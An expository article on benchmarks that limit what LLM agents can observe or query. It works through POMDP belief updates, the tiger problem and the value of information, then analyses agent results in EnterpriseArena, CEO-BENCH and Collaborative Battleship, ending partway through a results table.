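# Benchmarks that ration what LLM agents can see: how limits on queries and actions change what agents check

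## Hidden state, checks and budgets

Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) hide most of the environment from an AI agent and limit how much it can find out. The agent may have a fixed number of questions, have to pay for each one, or have to use a turn to ask instead of acting. Researchers have built such benchmarks around a simulated company, a game of Battleship, medical diagnosis, web search and programming. They want to know whether an agent finds out enough before it acts, and whether it stops looking when another look is no longer worthwhile.

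It is hard to interpret why an agent makes few checks, though. The agent may have been careless, or the limit may have been so tight that checking was pointless. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what the best possible agent would have done under the same limit. The tools for working that out come from decision theory and are much older than language models.

### Agents and what they cannot see

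A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of earlier actions and results, then writes its next action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are short pieces of text in a fixed format that name a function, such as a search or a database lookup, and give its inputs. The model's only information about its situation comes from its training, the task and the record.

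The standard model for deciding in such conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to AI, and the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define the environments of LLM agents. A POMDP has a set of states, which are the ways the world could be, a set of actions, and a set of observations. It also specifies how likely each action is to turn one state into another, how likely each observation is after an action, and what reward each action earns in each state. The state is hidden from the agent, which sees only observations that may be incomplete or wrong.

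What the agent can do is keep a belief, a probability for each possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it revises its old belief b into a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states s the world might have been in. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action moved the world from s to s′, so the sum gives the probability of s′ before the observation is taken into account. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state, and multiplying by it shifts probability toward the states that fit the observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correctly updated belief contains everything in the past that matters for choosing well, so the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) can depend on the belief alone.

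An LLM agent normally has no such table of probabilities, only its text record. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, argue that a model's reasoning can approximate Bayes' rule without being trained to do so, but that the resulting belief goes wrong when the record holds no informative observations. The agent therefore has to gather them. An action taken to learn about the hidden state is a check, while an action that changes the environment or ends the task, such as opening a door or giving an answer, is a commitment. The mathematics works without this distinction. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, every action does some of both. For example, a robot loses time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns that it is in a dead end when it crashes into a wall. Benchmark designers make the distinction when they decide which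 actions to ration.

### Free looks and bought looks

Partial observability alone does not create a budget problem. In WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that Li and colleagues give as an example, the agent sees only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page. It must remember what was on other pages, but it gets a new view with every action, and these views don't count against a separate budget. Most research on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, restricts observation even less. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) point out that it usually gives the agent a free measurement of the state at every step, although measurements can be expensive in materials design, medicine or planetary exploration.

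*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a game where they move over a grid, collecting keys on the way to a door. The agent always sees the 5-by-5 window around it without using energy. It must scan to see further and measure to resolve cells whose content is still undetermined, and both actions use energy that it also needs for moving reliably. The stronger models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gathered most of their information in the first few steps and then mainly moved. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka judge that some agents gathered too little information and others too much. However, their main experiment also included noise, hazards that spread and controls that drift, so its success rates (at most 50% on any grid size) cannot be attributed to the energy required for looking.

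### Cap, price and shared slot

Designers make looks scarce in three ways, often in combination.

A cap is a hard limit on the number of checks or tool calls. Checks within the cap carry no penalty, so an agent with no other reason to hurry may as well use them all. A cap matters only if it is binding, meaning it changes what the agent does, so a limit of 100 searches doesn't affect an agent that would stop after six.

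A benchmark can impose a penalty for each check by deducting money or score, or by discounting the final reward. Unlike a cap, a penalty affects even the first check. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) uses a simple version in which the agent chooses at every step both an action and whether to measure the result. Measuring subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, and the agent can still act in the same step.

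When checks and commitments share a slot, each check uses up a turn or action that the agent could have used to commit. In the training environments of *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), probes that reveal hidden parameters share one budget of turns with decisions that change the state. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap with a shared slot. Its agent runs a simulated company, gets at most 20 tool calls a month, and must use the month's only action if it wants to close the books. How much an agent gives up by checking depends on what else it could have done with the turn, which may be little in a quiet month and a great deal in a crisis.

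### The tiger problem

Whether an agent should check depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after the check instead of before it, minus the value of the resources the check uses. The gain comes entirely from cases in which the result would change the decision. If the agent would make the same decision whatever the result, the check has negative value because it still uses resources.

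The tiger problem in Kaelbling and colleagues is the usual small example of hidden state. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. The agent also can't decline to act. An agent with one action left and no idea where the tiger is will therefore listen, even though it can no longer use what it hears, because listening loses 1 and a blind guess loses 45 on average.

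That last feature makes it harder to see when listening is worthwhile. Two changes to the original game address this: the agent can walk away for 0, and the game ends when it walks away or opens a door. The agent should now open a door only if the expected payoff of doing so is above zero, which means it must be more than 100/110, or about 91%, sure that the door is safe.

Suppose the cap is one listen. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the right-hand door is safe rises from 50% to 85%. Opening that door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should walk away. It should also walk away if it hears the tiger on the right. Since neither result would change its decision, the best agent with a cap of one does not listen at all and earns 0.

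With a cap of two, the two listens agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. When they agree, the agent's belief rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 97%, and opening a door is worthwhile. When they disagree, its belief returns to 50% and it opens neither door. Averaged over all games, opening doors yields 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = 4.975, and subtracting 1 for each of the two listens leaves 2.975.

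A third listen adds surprisingly little. If the first two disagree, a third cannot raise the agent's belief above 91%, so the agent leaves without using it. If they agree, the third is barely worth its cost. The agent then opens only if all three agree, and its expected earnings rise to about 3.06. The same calculation, working backwards from the last permitted listen, gives the other rows below.

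| Cap on listens | Best play | Average listens | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Walk away at once | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Listen twice; open if both agree, otherwise walk away | 2 | 2.975 |
| 3 | Listen twice; walk away if they disagree, otherwise listen again and open only if all three agree | 2.7 | 3.06 |
| 4 | Listen until one side leads by three or the listens run out; open if the lead is at least two | 3.4 | 4.32 |
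| None | Listen until one side leads by three, then open | 4.2 | 5.16 |

A penalty for listening can have the same effect as a cap. Even with no cap, the best agent again walks away without listening if the penalty is above about 2.49 per listen. In both cases the agent decides without investigating because that is the best policy, so a low number of checks doesn't by itself show that an agent is careless.

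In the original game, listening takes a turn that could be used to open a door, so each listen delays the prize behind the next pair of doors. Over a long series of games, the best rule is therefore to listen until one side leads by two. This earns about 1.08 per turn, while holding out for a lead of three earns about 0.98, even though holding out earns more per game. The right amount of checking also depends on how accurate each check is. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if a listen is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

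### When one check looks worthless

The tiger table shows that the rule "keep checking while the next check raises the expected reward" can make an agent stop too early. The first listen does not raise the expected reward on its own, so an agent that looks only one step ahead refuses it. That is the right choice when the agent is capped at one listen, but with no cap, refusing lowers its average reward by 5.16.

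Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, describe the general case. Their agent must pick the best of several items and can first take noisy measurements, each at a cost. In one example, the agent chooses between an item of known value and an uncertain one. A single measurement seems to cost more than it is worth, although several in a row would be worth their cost, so the one-step rule, which considers only the next measurement, stops before measuring anything. They had seen the same failure when tuning industrial imaging machines, where the rule almost never measured the most uncertain options, even those likely to turn out best. Their remedy is to estimate the value of a batch of measurements of one item, take only one of them, and then reassess.

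The exact solution includes the value of being able to continue. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which considers an LLM agent deciding whether to escalate a problem, compares waiting to holding a stock option. On average, more evidence leaves the belief unchanged, but being able to see it before choosing has value. Dynamic programming over beliefs gives the best policy by solving the last decision first and working back, as in the table.

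Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value, and economists have argued since then about how general this slow start is. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that, under a natural way of measuring the amount of information, returns diminish from the beginning and the first small amount is always worth something if the decision is not trivial. This result is not much help to an agent with tools, because the designer chooses the size of each piece of information, such as one listen or one lab test, and a piece can easily be too small to change a decision.

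### Telling prudence from neglect

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play the tiger game itself, with the original payoffs and up to 20 turns. The model received one sensor reading at the start without having to request it. In one version it saw only the latest observation, and in another it kept a summary of its beliefs in plain language. Both versions opened a door on the first turn in all 40 games and won 32, for an average return of −12. In a third version, separate software computed the exact belief probabilities and gave them to the model. The model then listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, won 38 of 40 games and had an average return of about +3.

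The model neglected a worthwhile check here. The cap of 20 turns was nowhere near binding, and at a belief of 85%, listening again (−1) beats opening a door (−6.5) even for an agent that looks only one step ahead. When given the probabilities, the model behaved much like the lead-by-two rule, which from the same starting point would listen about 1.7 times and win 97% of games. The sample is small, the confidence intervals on the returns overlap, and a repeat with the same prompt won only 21 of 25 games. On a larger task about attacking a simulated network, providing the exact belief did not clearly improve returns. Still, the jump from no listens to more than one suggests that the model could weigh a check sensibly once it had the probabilities, and that it had been failing to work them out or to think of doing so.

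Fang and Ke found a similar effect by changing only the prompt. In one of their tasks, a hidden fault shifted every movement of a robot arm by a constant amount. Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded in 80% of runs when prompted to make diagnostic moves before planning, compared with 6% under the best of four other planning methods. For GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 12%. All methods had the same 100-step limit, so the better results did not come from a larger budget.

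Judgements like these need a reference policy, meaning the best or nearly the best way to play under the same limits. Agents are more often compared with a player who has full information, which can mislead. In the tiger game, such a player always earns 10, while an agent that plays perfectly under a cap of two earns 2.975, about 30% of that. Shen and colleagues score their agents on a scale from 0 for a default policy to 1 for the full-information optimum, and they acknowledge that an agent without full information may be unable to reach 1. The scale is safe for comparing two agents under the same budget, but an agent's distance from 1 combines its own mistakes with the effect of the budget.

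### Two senses of "learn"

Learning to work within a budget can mean two things. An agent may adapt within an episode, where the prompt states that three checks are available and the model plans accordingly while its weights stay fixed. Or developers may train the model under a budget, so that reward changes its weights over many episodes. In the tiger game, an agent that adapts within an episode would read that the cap is one, work out that listening is useless, and walk away. An agent trained only on games with a cap of two might learn to listen twice without understanding why, and there is no guarantee about what it would do with a cap of one or four.

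Most benchmarks give a finished model the rules and test only how it adapts within the episode, so a poor score leaves open whether training would have fixed the problem. Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight Qwen model on three families of their environments, which raised its average score across five families from 0.204 to 0.815. That is a large gain under a shared budget of turns, but the model was also learning to use the tools and to plan over a long horizon, and the average does not show how much of the gain came from using turns better. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies exploration with explicit costs. Even in its simple settings, neither prompting nor reinforcement learning produced optimal behaviour, and agents balanced cost and performance better when they also received an estimate of how uncertain their situation was.

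## EnterpriseArena: a company whose accounts must be closed to be seen

In EnterpriseArena, a simulated company that Han and colleagues released in March 2026, an LLM agent serves as chief financial officer for 132 months. The agent can make at most 20 tool calls a month, each of which takes $5,000 off its final score, and closing the books uses a shared slot. Most of the first 11 models tested went bankrupt in most of their runs, and all of them made far fewer calls than the cap allowed. The rules and the published counts of each agent's actions are detailed enough to work out whether the limits caused these results.

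### The rules

The company lends to consumers and starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. It pays out new loans at once but collects interest and repayments later, so it can run out of cash even when its business looks healthy. Random monthly changes affect profit margins, borrower growth and the share of payments the company collects. The agent cannot influence interest rates, stock prices or the rest of the economy, which follow an anonymised version of real data from 2015 to 2025.

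The agent has four tools. The bank-balance tool returns the company's cash. The document tool opens financial statements, the ledger, contracts and similar records. The market tool gives indicators such as bond yields and expected stock market volatility. The forecast tool projects cash flow from assumptions the agent can set, such as loan growth. The agent also has a notepad, which it needs because its conversation history resets every month. Reading and writing notes doesn't count toward the cap, and the five latest notes appear automatically.

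Each month ends with exactly one of three actions: closing the books, requesting equity or debt funding, or passing. If cash ever falls below zero, the run ends with a score of 0. An agent that reaches the end receives:

Score = 5 × revenue in the last 12 months + final cash − $5,000 × total tool calls

The charge for calls comes off the score and not the bank balance, so checking cannot bankrupt the company.

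Funding is slow and uncertain, so an agent must request it well before it runs out of cash. The chance that an equity request succeeds depends on the stock market and falls by a quarter after each earlier success. The chance for a debt request depends on interest rates and starts to fall once the company owes more than half the value of its equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested after a delay of one to six months, with each delay equally likely.

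### A month with open books

Suppose an agent passed last month without closing the books and now wants to know whether the company needs money. It can buy the current bank balance for $5,000, but the financial documents contain old statements and fragments of newer records, because only closing the books reconciles the ledger. The agent can see that cash has fallen, but it may not be able to tell whether the company made more loans or borrowers paid late. The forecast tool doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on assumptions that the agent can base only on outdated accounts.

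The agent must then choose whether to close the ledger, request funds, or pass and do neither. Closing the ledger gives it reconciled accounts for the following month but postpones any funding request. Requesting funds may bring in money but leaves the ledger open for another month.

The harm from postponing a request depends on how long the company's cash will last. With three months of cash, a successful request brings the money in time with probability 3/6 if made now and 2/6 if made next month, so closing the books first can add up to 17 percentage points to the risk of bankruptcy. With seven months or more, the money from a successful request arrives in time either way. Postponing then does little harm, and an early warning is also most useful then.

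### Eleven models and two professionals

Han and colleagues tested every model in the same agent loop and averaged the results over five runs. Two senior finance professionals also played, using the same tools and actions.

| Player | Runs survived | Average score ($M) | Tool calls per month | Months closing books | Months passing | Money raised ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 0.2 | 94.3% | 2.3% | 207.1 |
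| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 2.2 | 28.1% | 58.4% | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 1.2 | 10.0% | 82.9% | 61.9 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 3.3 | 9.7% | 82.4% | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 3.1 | 26.4% | 69.5% | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 16.1 | 1.4 | 17.0% | 60.9% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 3.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 25.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 4.2% | 88.9% | 11.4 |
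| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 0 | 1.5 | 20.1% | 76.1% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 0 | 4.8 | 14.6% | 83.4% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 99.1% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0 | 4.6 | 6.9% | 92.5% | 0 |

The professionals closed the books almost every month and made only about 26 tool calls each in the whole simulation, which suggests they got most of what they needed from the closed accounts. Every model passed in more than half of its months. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, is among the smallest but did much better than the far larger Qwen3.5-397B.

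The human result comes from only two people, and they may have had an advantage. Before the tests, two experts checked the simulator's financial realism, and their years of experience (more than 8 and more than 14) match the players'. If they were the same people, they had already seen how the company tends to develop.

Most of the difference in scores comes from whether runs survive. Since a bankrupt run scores 0, GLM-5's single surviving run out of five must have scored about $146 million, close to the professionals' average. Qwen3.5-9B's four surviving runs averaged about $98.5 million.

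With five runs per model, one lucky run raises a model's survival rate by 20 percentage points. Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16%, but the models' rates in their table average 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably the reason. Its 50% survival rate cannot come from five runs, and the average and spread of its scores fit two runs, one of which survived. The other ten models together survived eight of their 50 runs, which is exactly 16%.

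### Two bankruptcies

In a GPT-5.4 run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the model began well, making nine calls in the opening month. The cash-flow statement showed that the business had generated only $170,000 from operations in the past year while spending a net $52.1 million on loan growth, and the model concluded that the company had to slow its growth or raise capital soon. It then ran the forecast tool with the default assumptions, although it had noticed that the assumed 6% lending rate didn't fit the market rates it had just looked up. The forecast showed cash doubling to $30.6 million within a year, and the model decided that the company didn't need funding.

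Over the next 26 months GPT-5.4 made 11 calls and passed every time. Cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24, sank to $1.9 million in month 34 and recovered to about $15 million by month 52. The model made its last call, a forecast, in month 46. In month 57 it described a balance of $10.66 million as healthy when the company had $6.3 million. In month 58 it cited $6.3 million when the company had $0.55 million. The company was bankrupt a month later.

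The model was no longer using tools, so these outdated figures must have come from the monthly updates. Two successive updates showed the balance falling by more than $4 million, but the model's history resets each month, so it would have needed its notes to compare them. One call to the bank-balance tool would have given it the true figure.

In the run that Han and colleagues trace, Qwen3.5-397B made 100 calls by month 33 and still went bankrupt. Of those calls, 46 were for market data, 45 for forecasts and nine for the bank balance. It never opened the financial documents or closed the books. It used the forecasts to compare loan growth rates of 0.89%, 2% and 3%, chose 3% in month 18, and kept confirming that choice while the actual loan portfolio shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. GPT-5.4 wrote in its own run that it had no action for controlling growth directly. If that is right,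 Qwen3.5-397B was comparing settings it could not apply. It did not request emergency funding until month 33, when it had $261,000 left, and it then ran out of cash.

This agent checked less than its number of tool calls suggests. A forecast costs $5,000, the same as a bank balance, but the agent learns nothing new about the company when it enters its own outdated assumptions.

### Which limit binds

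The cap did not constrain these 11 models. The model that made the most calls averaged 4.8 a month, less than a quarter of the allowance. Individual months could be busier, but GPT-5.4 used only nine calls even in its thorough opening month.

In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran four models in EnterpriseArena for 50 test episodes each. Without special guidance, Gemini 3.5 Flash came close to the cap, averaging 18.94 calls a month, so the cap probably stopped it in many months. But it repeatedly requested the same cash and market figures within a single month, so a higher cap would hardly have helped. It raised no money and never survived an episode.

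The price is too low to explain the missing checks. At 2.2 calls a month, Qwen3.5-9B would make about 290 calls in a full run. They would cost about $1.45 million, compared with its average score of $78.8 million. If survival is worth $98.5 million, as it was on average for this model, a call is worth its price when it raises the chance of survival by one in 20,000. The charge would matter more to an agent that used all 2,640 calls it was allowed, which would cost $13.2 million, but no model in the first test came near that number. It is also unclear how well the agents knew the price, because the general prompt states the cap but not the charge, although some models referred to other parts of the score formula in their reasoning.

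Closing the books takes the same monthly slot as requesting funds, so an agent in urgent need of money may be right to leave the books open. But most models requested funds in fewer than 10% of months, and the highest rate was 17%, by Llama-3-8B. In the months when they passed, the models could have closed the books without giving up another action.

This argument assumes that closing the books has no other cost, and the published rules include none. The $5,000 charge applies to tool calls, and closing is an action. Lu and colleagues describe loans maturing and the company paying its expenses when the agent closes the books, but these are ordinary monthly events, and in a run they reproduce, a funding request also moves the simulation forward a month. An agent that passes could therefore close instead and have better information next month for free. The limits do not explain why the models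 so rarely did this.

### Whether closing would have saved them

These results don't show that leaving the books open caused the companies to fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed its books in 26.4% of months and survived 20% of its runs, while Mistral-Small closed them in 20.1% and never survived. Qwen3.5-397B survived one of its five runs without ever closing its books. Across the 11 models, the correlation between closing the books and survival is about 0.5, but only about 0.1 without Qwen3.5-9B.

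The amount of money raised separates the models better. Every model with a surviving run raised at least $25.9 million on average, while the others raised at most $11.4 million. Part of this difference arises because a company that survives longer has more time to raise money. The timing is more informative. The professionals built up more than $150 million of cash early in the simulation, while most models stayed near their starting balance until conditions worsened. Most failures came around months 40 to 60.

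The score formula may also make checking the accounts less useful. Equity funding adds to cash, which counts fully toward the score, and the formula deducts nothing for the shares the company gives up. Raising more equity improves both the company's chance of survival and its score in almost any month, whatever the books show, so the decision to raise it may seldom depend on what a check reveals. The professionals raised $131.1 million in equity, and final cash made up $136.7 million of their $152.2 million average score.

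GPT-5.4 declined to raise money partly to avoid diluting the existing shareholders. A real finance chief would take that concern seriously, but the benchmark's score does not count dilution. One month before bankruptcy, the model wrote that the score counted revenue and cash, and in the same sentence decided against funding.

The shared slot could still limit an agent that understood all this, because it could not ask for equity in any month it spent closing the books. But it would have time for both. According to Lu and colleagues, the simulator rejects a new request while an earlier one is pending, and a successful request can take six months to pay out, so the agent could close the books while it waited. Neither they nor Han's team calculated an optimal policy, so nobody has measured how much regular closing helps an agent that already raises money early.

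### Observation, timing and the size of requests

In a revised version of the study, Han and colleagues tested 23 models in four agent frameworks, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its memory and tools. Only 15.4% of runs survived, almost the same as before, and larger models again did not reliably do better. The low survival rate therefore holds beyond the first set of models and across different frameworks.

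The revised version describes failures that start with observation and then affect the timing of actions and the size of funding requests. In the earlier runs, for example, GPT-5.4 relied on old balances and didn't ask for money when it needed it. Qwen3.5-397B kept consulting forecasts that contained little information about the actual company, and asked for money when it had almost none left. Poor information contributed to bad timing in both cases, but neither agent had run out of calls.

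Among agents that do raise money, the size of each request also seems to matter. The averages in the first version imply that each professional had about three successful requests, worth roughly $69 million each. Qwen3.5-9B had about four, worth roughly $24 million each, and it needed many more attempts because only 24% of its requests succeeded, compared with 75% of the professionals'. In the published formula, the chance of raising equity doesn't depend on the amount requested, and each success makes the next one less likely. This favours a few large requests over many small ones, although Lu and colleagues report that the simulator also limits the size of a single request according to market conditions and the company's finances.

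An agent using Grok 4.1 Fast with a running summary of its past also made a cruder error when it decided to raise $18 million but entered the amount as 18. It did this more than once, and the simulator rejected the requests because an earlier one was still pending. In the same episode, an ordinary Grok agent closed the books in month 31 after correctly noting that cash had fallen by about $7.4 million to $14.2 million, but it wrongly concluded that there was no risk of bankruptcy. It requested equity in month 32, with $6.2 million left, and by month 33 it had $683,000.

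### Changing the advice but not the limits

The best available evidence on whether the limits cause the failures comes from changing the agents' behaviour while keeping the limits fixed. Lu and colleagues gave their agents a procedural graph, a map of a task's steps with advice on when to move from one to another. Before each action, the same language model read the relevant part of the map and turned it into advice for the current situation. The agents and their tools were otherwise unchanged.

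| Model | Survival without graph | Survival with graph | Calls per month without graph | Calls per month with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 58% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 34% | 0.89 | 3.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 18.94 | 12.53 |

Survival rose for three of the four models, while the number of calls rose for two and fell for two. The guided Claude and Gemini Pro agents made more forecast and market checks before deciding on funding. Gemini Flash made fewer redundant checks and lasted about seven months longer on average, although it still always went bankrupt. Lu and colleagues found that survival was associated with requesting money in stable months, before the company needed it. Even without the graph, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised $152 million on average and survived 44% of its runs, although it checked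 less often than the human professionals had in the original study.

In a separate experiment, a language model revised the graph by comparing successful and failed runs. This finally worked for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first revision added an instruction to check cash and forecast how long it would last before making a funding decision, and survival on 20 validation episodes rose from 0% to 45%. The next revision added an instruction to reread saved notes. Survival rose to 80%, and calls fell to 3.08 a month, from 17.23 for the original agent. On 20 new test episodes, the agent survived 85% of the time with the final graph and 0% without it.

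These results show that an agent can do much better under the same cap while making far fewer calls, but better checking may not have produced the whole gain. The simulator used here has crises in months 32, 59 and 112 of every episode, so a graph developed from earlier episodes can help the agent prepare for crises that an unguided agent can't know about. The survival rates also differ from those in the original study. Without guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro survived only three of 50 runs here, compared with probably one of two in the original study. Differences in the agent's instructions or in the simulator may have contributed, as well as chance.

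No one has yet published results for the same agent playing EnterpriseArena under different caps or charges. The most useful variation would let the agent close the books in addition to its monthly action. If agents that now pass still didn't close the books, that would be direct evidence against the shared slot as the reason they don't.

### A company with an open database

A different simulation, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), removes most of the rationing. An agent runs a software start-up for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can query a database of 19 tables with SQL, write programs to analyse the results, and take as many turns as it likes in each simulated week. It has to pay for market research, but it can see ordinary company records without closing the books.

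The agent still cannot look up how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay or what quality they require. It has to infer these things from cancellations, complaints, sales and posts on simulated social media, while customers' preferences change and competitors improve their products. More queries can make its estimates more precise.

Most models also struggled under these conditions. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the initial $1 million. All of the models did worse than a program following fixed rules. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, became more passive once it had built up cash, and lost all its customers partway through the simulation. Its passivity resembles GPT-5.4's in EnterpriseArena, but Opus 4.8 had no monthly cap on queries and could look at its records without giving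 up another action.

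## Collaborative Battleship: fifteen questions and forty shots

When an agent fails in EnterpriseArena, the results rarely show whether it chose the wrong checks or made poor use of what they revealed. Collaborative Battleship is simple enough to separate these two failures. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) could calculate how informative each question was and which shot was most likely to hit, so they could replace one part of a model's play with the calculation and leave the rest unchanged.

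### The game

Two players, a captain and a spotter, work together on an 8×8 board that hides four ships, each two to five tiles long. The captain starts with a blank board and on each turn either asks the spotter a question or fires at a tile, which reveals what is there. The spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots, and the game ends when all the ships have sunk or the shots run out.

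The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship tiles found. Ships cover about 13 of the 64 tiles, so a captain who sinks them all in 20 shots scores about 0.79, and one who needs 30 scores about 0.60.

Asking a question doesn't lower the score or use up a shot. It takes a turn, but only the caps on questions and shots limit the number of turns, so the captain gives up only the chance to use that question later. An ideal captain would use all 15 questions unless the ships sank first, so the difficulty is in choosing what to ask and when.

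Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and put them in 21 pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles, for a total of 126 games. Players earned a 20-cent bonus for each hit, and each miss reduced their bonus by 10 cents. On average, captains asked 8.2 questions, fired 28.3 shots and scored 0.615, and spotters answered correctly 92.5% of the time. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.68).

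A program that asks nothing and always fires at the most probable tile scored 0.614 on the same boards. People's questions therefore did little more than make up for their disadvantage against software in working out where ships could still be.

### How much a yes or no can tell

An earlier version of the game tested only the questions. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) showed models a partly revealed 6×6 board and asked for one question about it. They compared the models' questions with ones that Anselm Rothe and colleagues had earlier collected from people for the same boards. Of the people's questions, 97% could reveal something new, compared with 59% of GPT-4's when its prompt included examples.

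Both studies measure a question by its expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the board that the answer should remove on average. In the newer game the spotter can also make mistakes. Suppose the captain's belief (its probabilities for the possible boards) implies that the true answer is "yes" with probability p, and the spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The captain then hears "yes" with probability

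q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The captain's uncertainty about what it will hear, measured in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the captain is certain which will come. But some of the uncertainty comes from the spotter's mistakes and has nothing to do with the ships. Even a captain who knew the whole board would be uncertain by H(ε), so the expected information gain is the difference:

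EIG = H(q) − H(ε)

With a 10% error rate, H(ε) is 0.469 bits. If the true answer is 50% likely to be "yes", the captain hears "yes" half the time (q = 0.5), and the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the maximum for any question at this error rate. If the true answer is 25% likely to be "yes", the captain hears "yes" 30% of the time (q = 0.3), H(q) is 0.881 and the gain is about 0.41 bits. If the captain already knows that the answer is "no", q is 0.1, so H(q) equals H(ε) and the gain is zero. Grand and colleagues call such questions redundant.

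Fifteen questions can therefore provide at most about 8 bits. There are roughly 2³⁰ possible boards, so finding the right one could take up to 30 bits, and the captain has to get the rest by shooting.

### Whether to ask or shoot

Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect the next shot, so the captain uses the probability of a hit to decide whether to ask or shoot. It finds its most informative question and calculates the hit probability of the best shot it could take after hearing the answer, averaged over both possible answers. It asks only if 0.95 times that average is higher than the hit probability of its best shot now. The 0.95 factor slightly favours shooting immediately.

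Suppose one ship tile is left and is equally likely to be at A, B, C or D. A shot now has a 25% chance of hitting. If the captain asks whether the tile is at A or B, the two places that fit the answer rise to 45% each. Since 0.95 × 45% is about 43%, which is more than 25%, the captain asks. If it hears "yes", it can ask whether the tile is at A or C, which would raise its best shot's chance of hitting to 81%, so it asks again. After a second "yes", the most informative question is whether the tile is at A, with an expected gain of 0.35 bits. But even a "no" would leave A tied as the most likely place, so neither answer would give the captain a better target, and it fires at A without asking.

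This rule looks only one question ahead, so it can reject a question that would help only when combined with another, like the first listen in the tiger game. It also doesn't account for how many questions are left. Grand and colleagues chose it because the exact solution takes far too much computation.

### Replacing one part at a time

Three models played captain: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, which is small and cheap. Each version of each captain played 54 games, three on each of the 18 boards from the human study. GPT-5 was always the spotter and wrote a short program to work out each answer. The calculations assumed that the spotter was wrong 10% of the time, although its error rate on the questions from the human games was about 6%.

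The Bayesian versions keep a large sample of possible boards and give more weight to those that fit the answers so far. To improve the questions, the model proposes several, and the software uses the sampled boards to pick the one with the highest information gain. The software also chooses better shots by firing at the tile that most often holds a ship in the weighted sample, and it improves timing by applying the ask-or-shoot rule.

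| Captain | F1 | Shots | Questions | Bits per question | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| with better questions | 0.393 | 29.4 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% |
| with better shots | 0.685 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% |
| with both | 0.741 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.1% |
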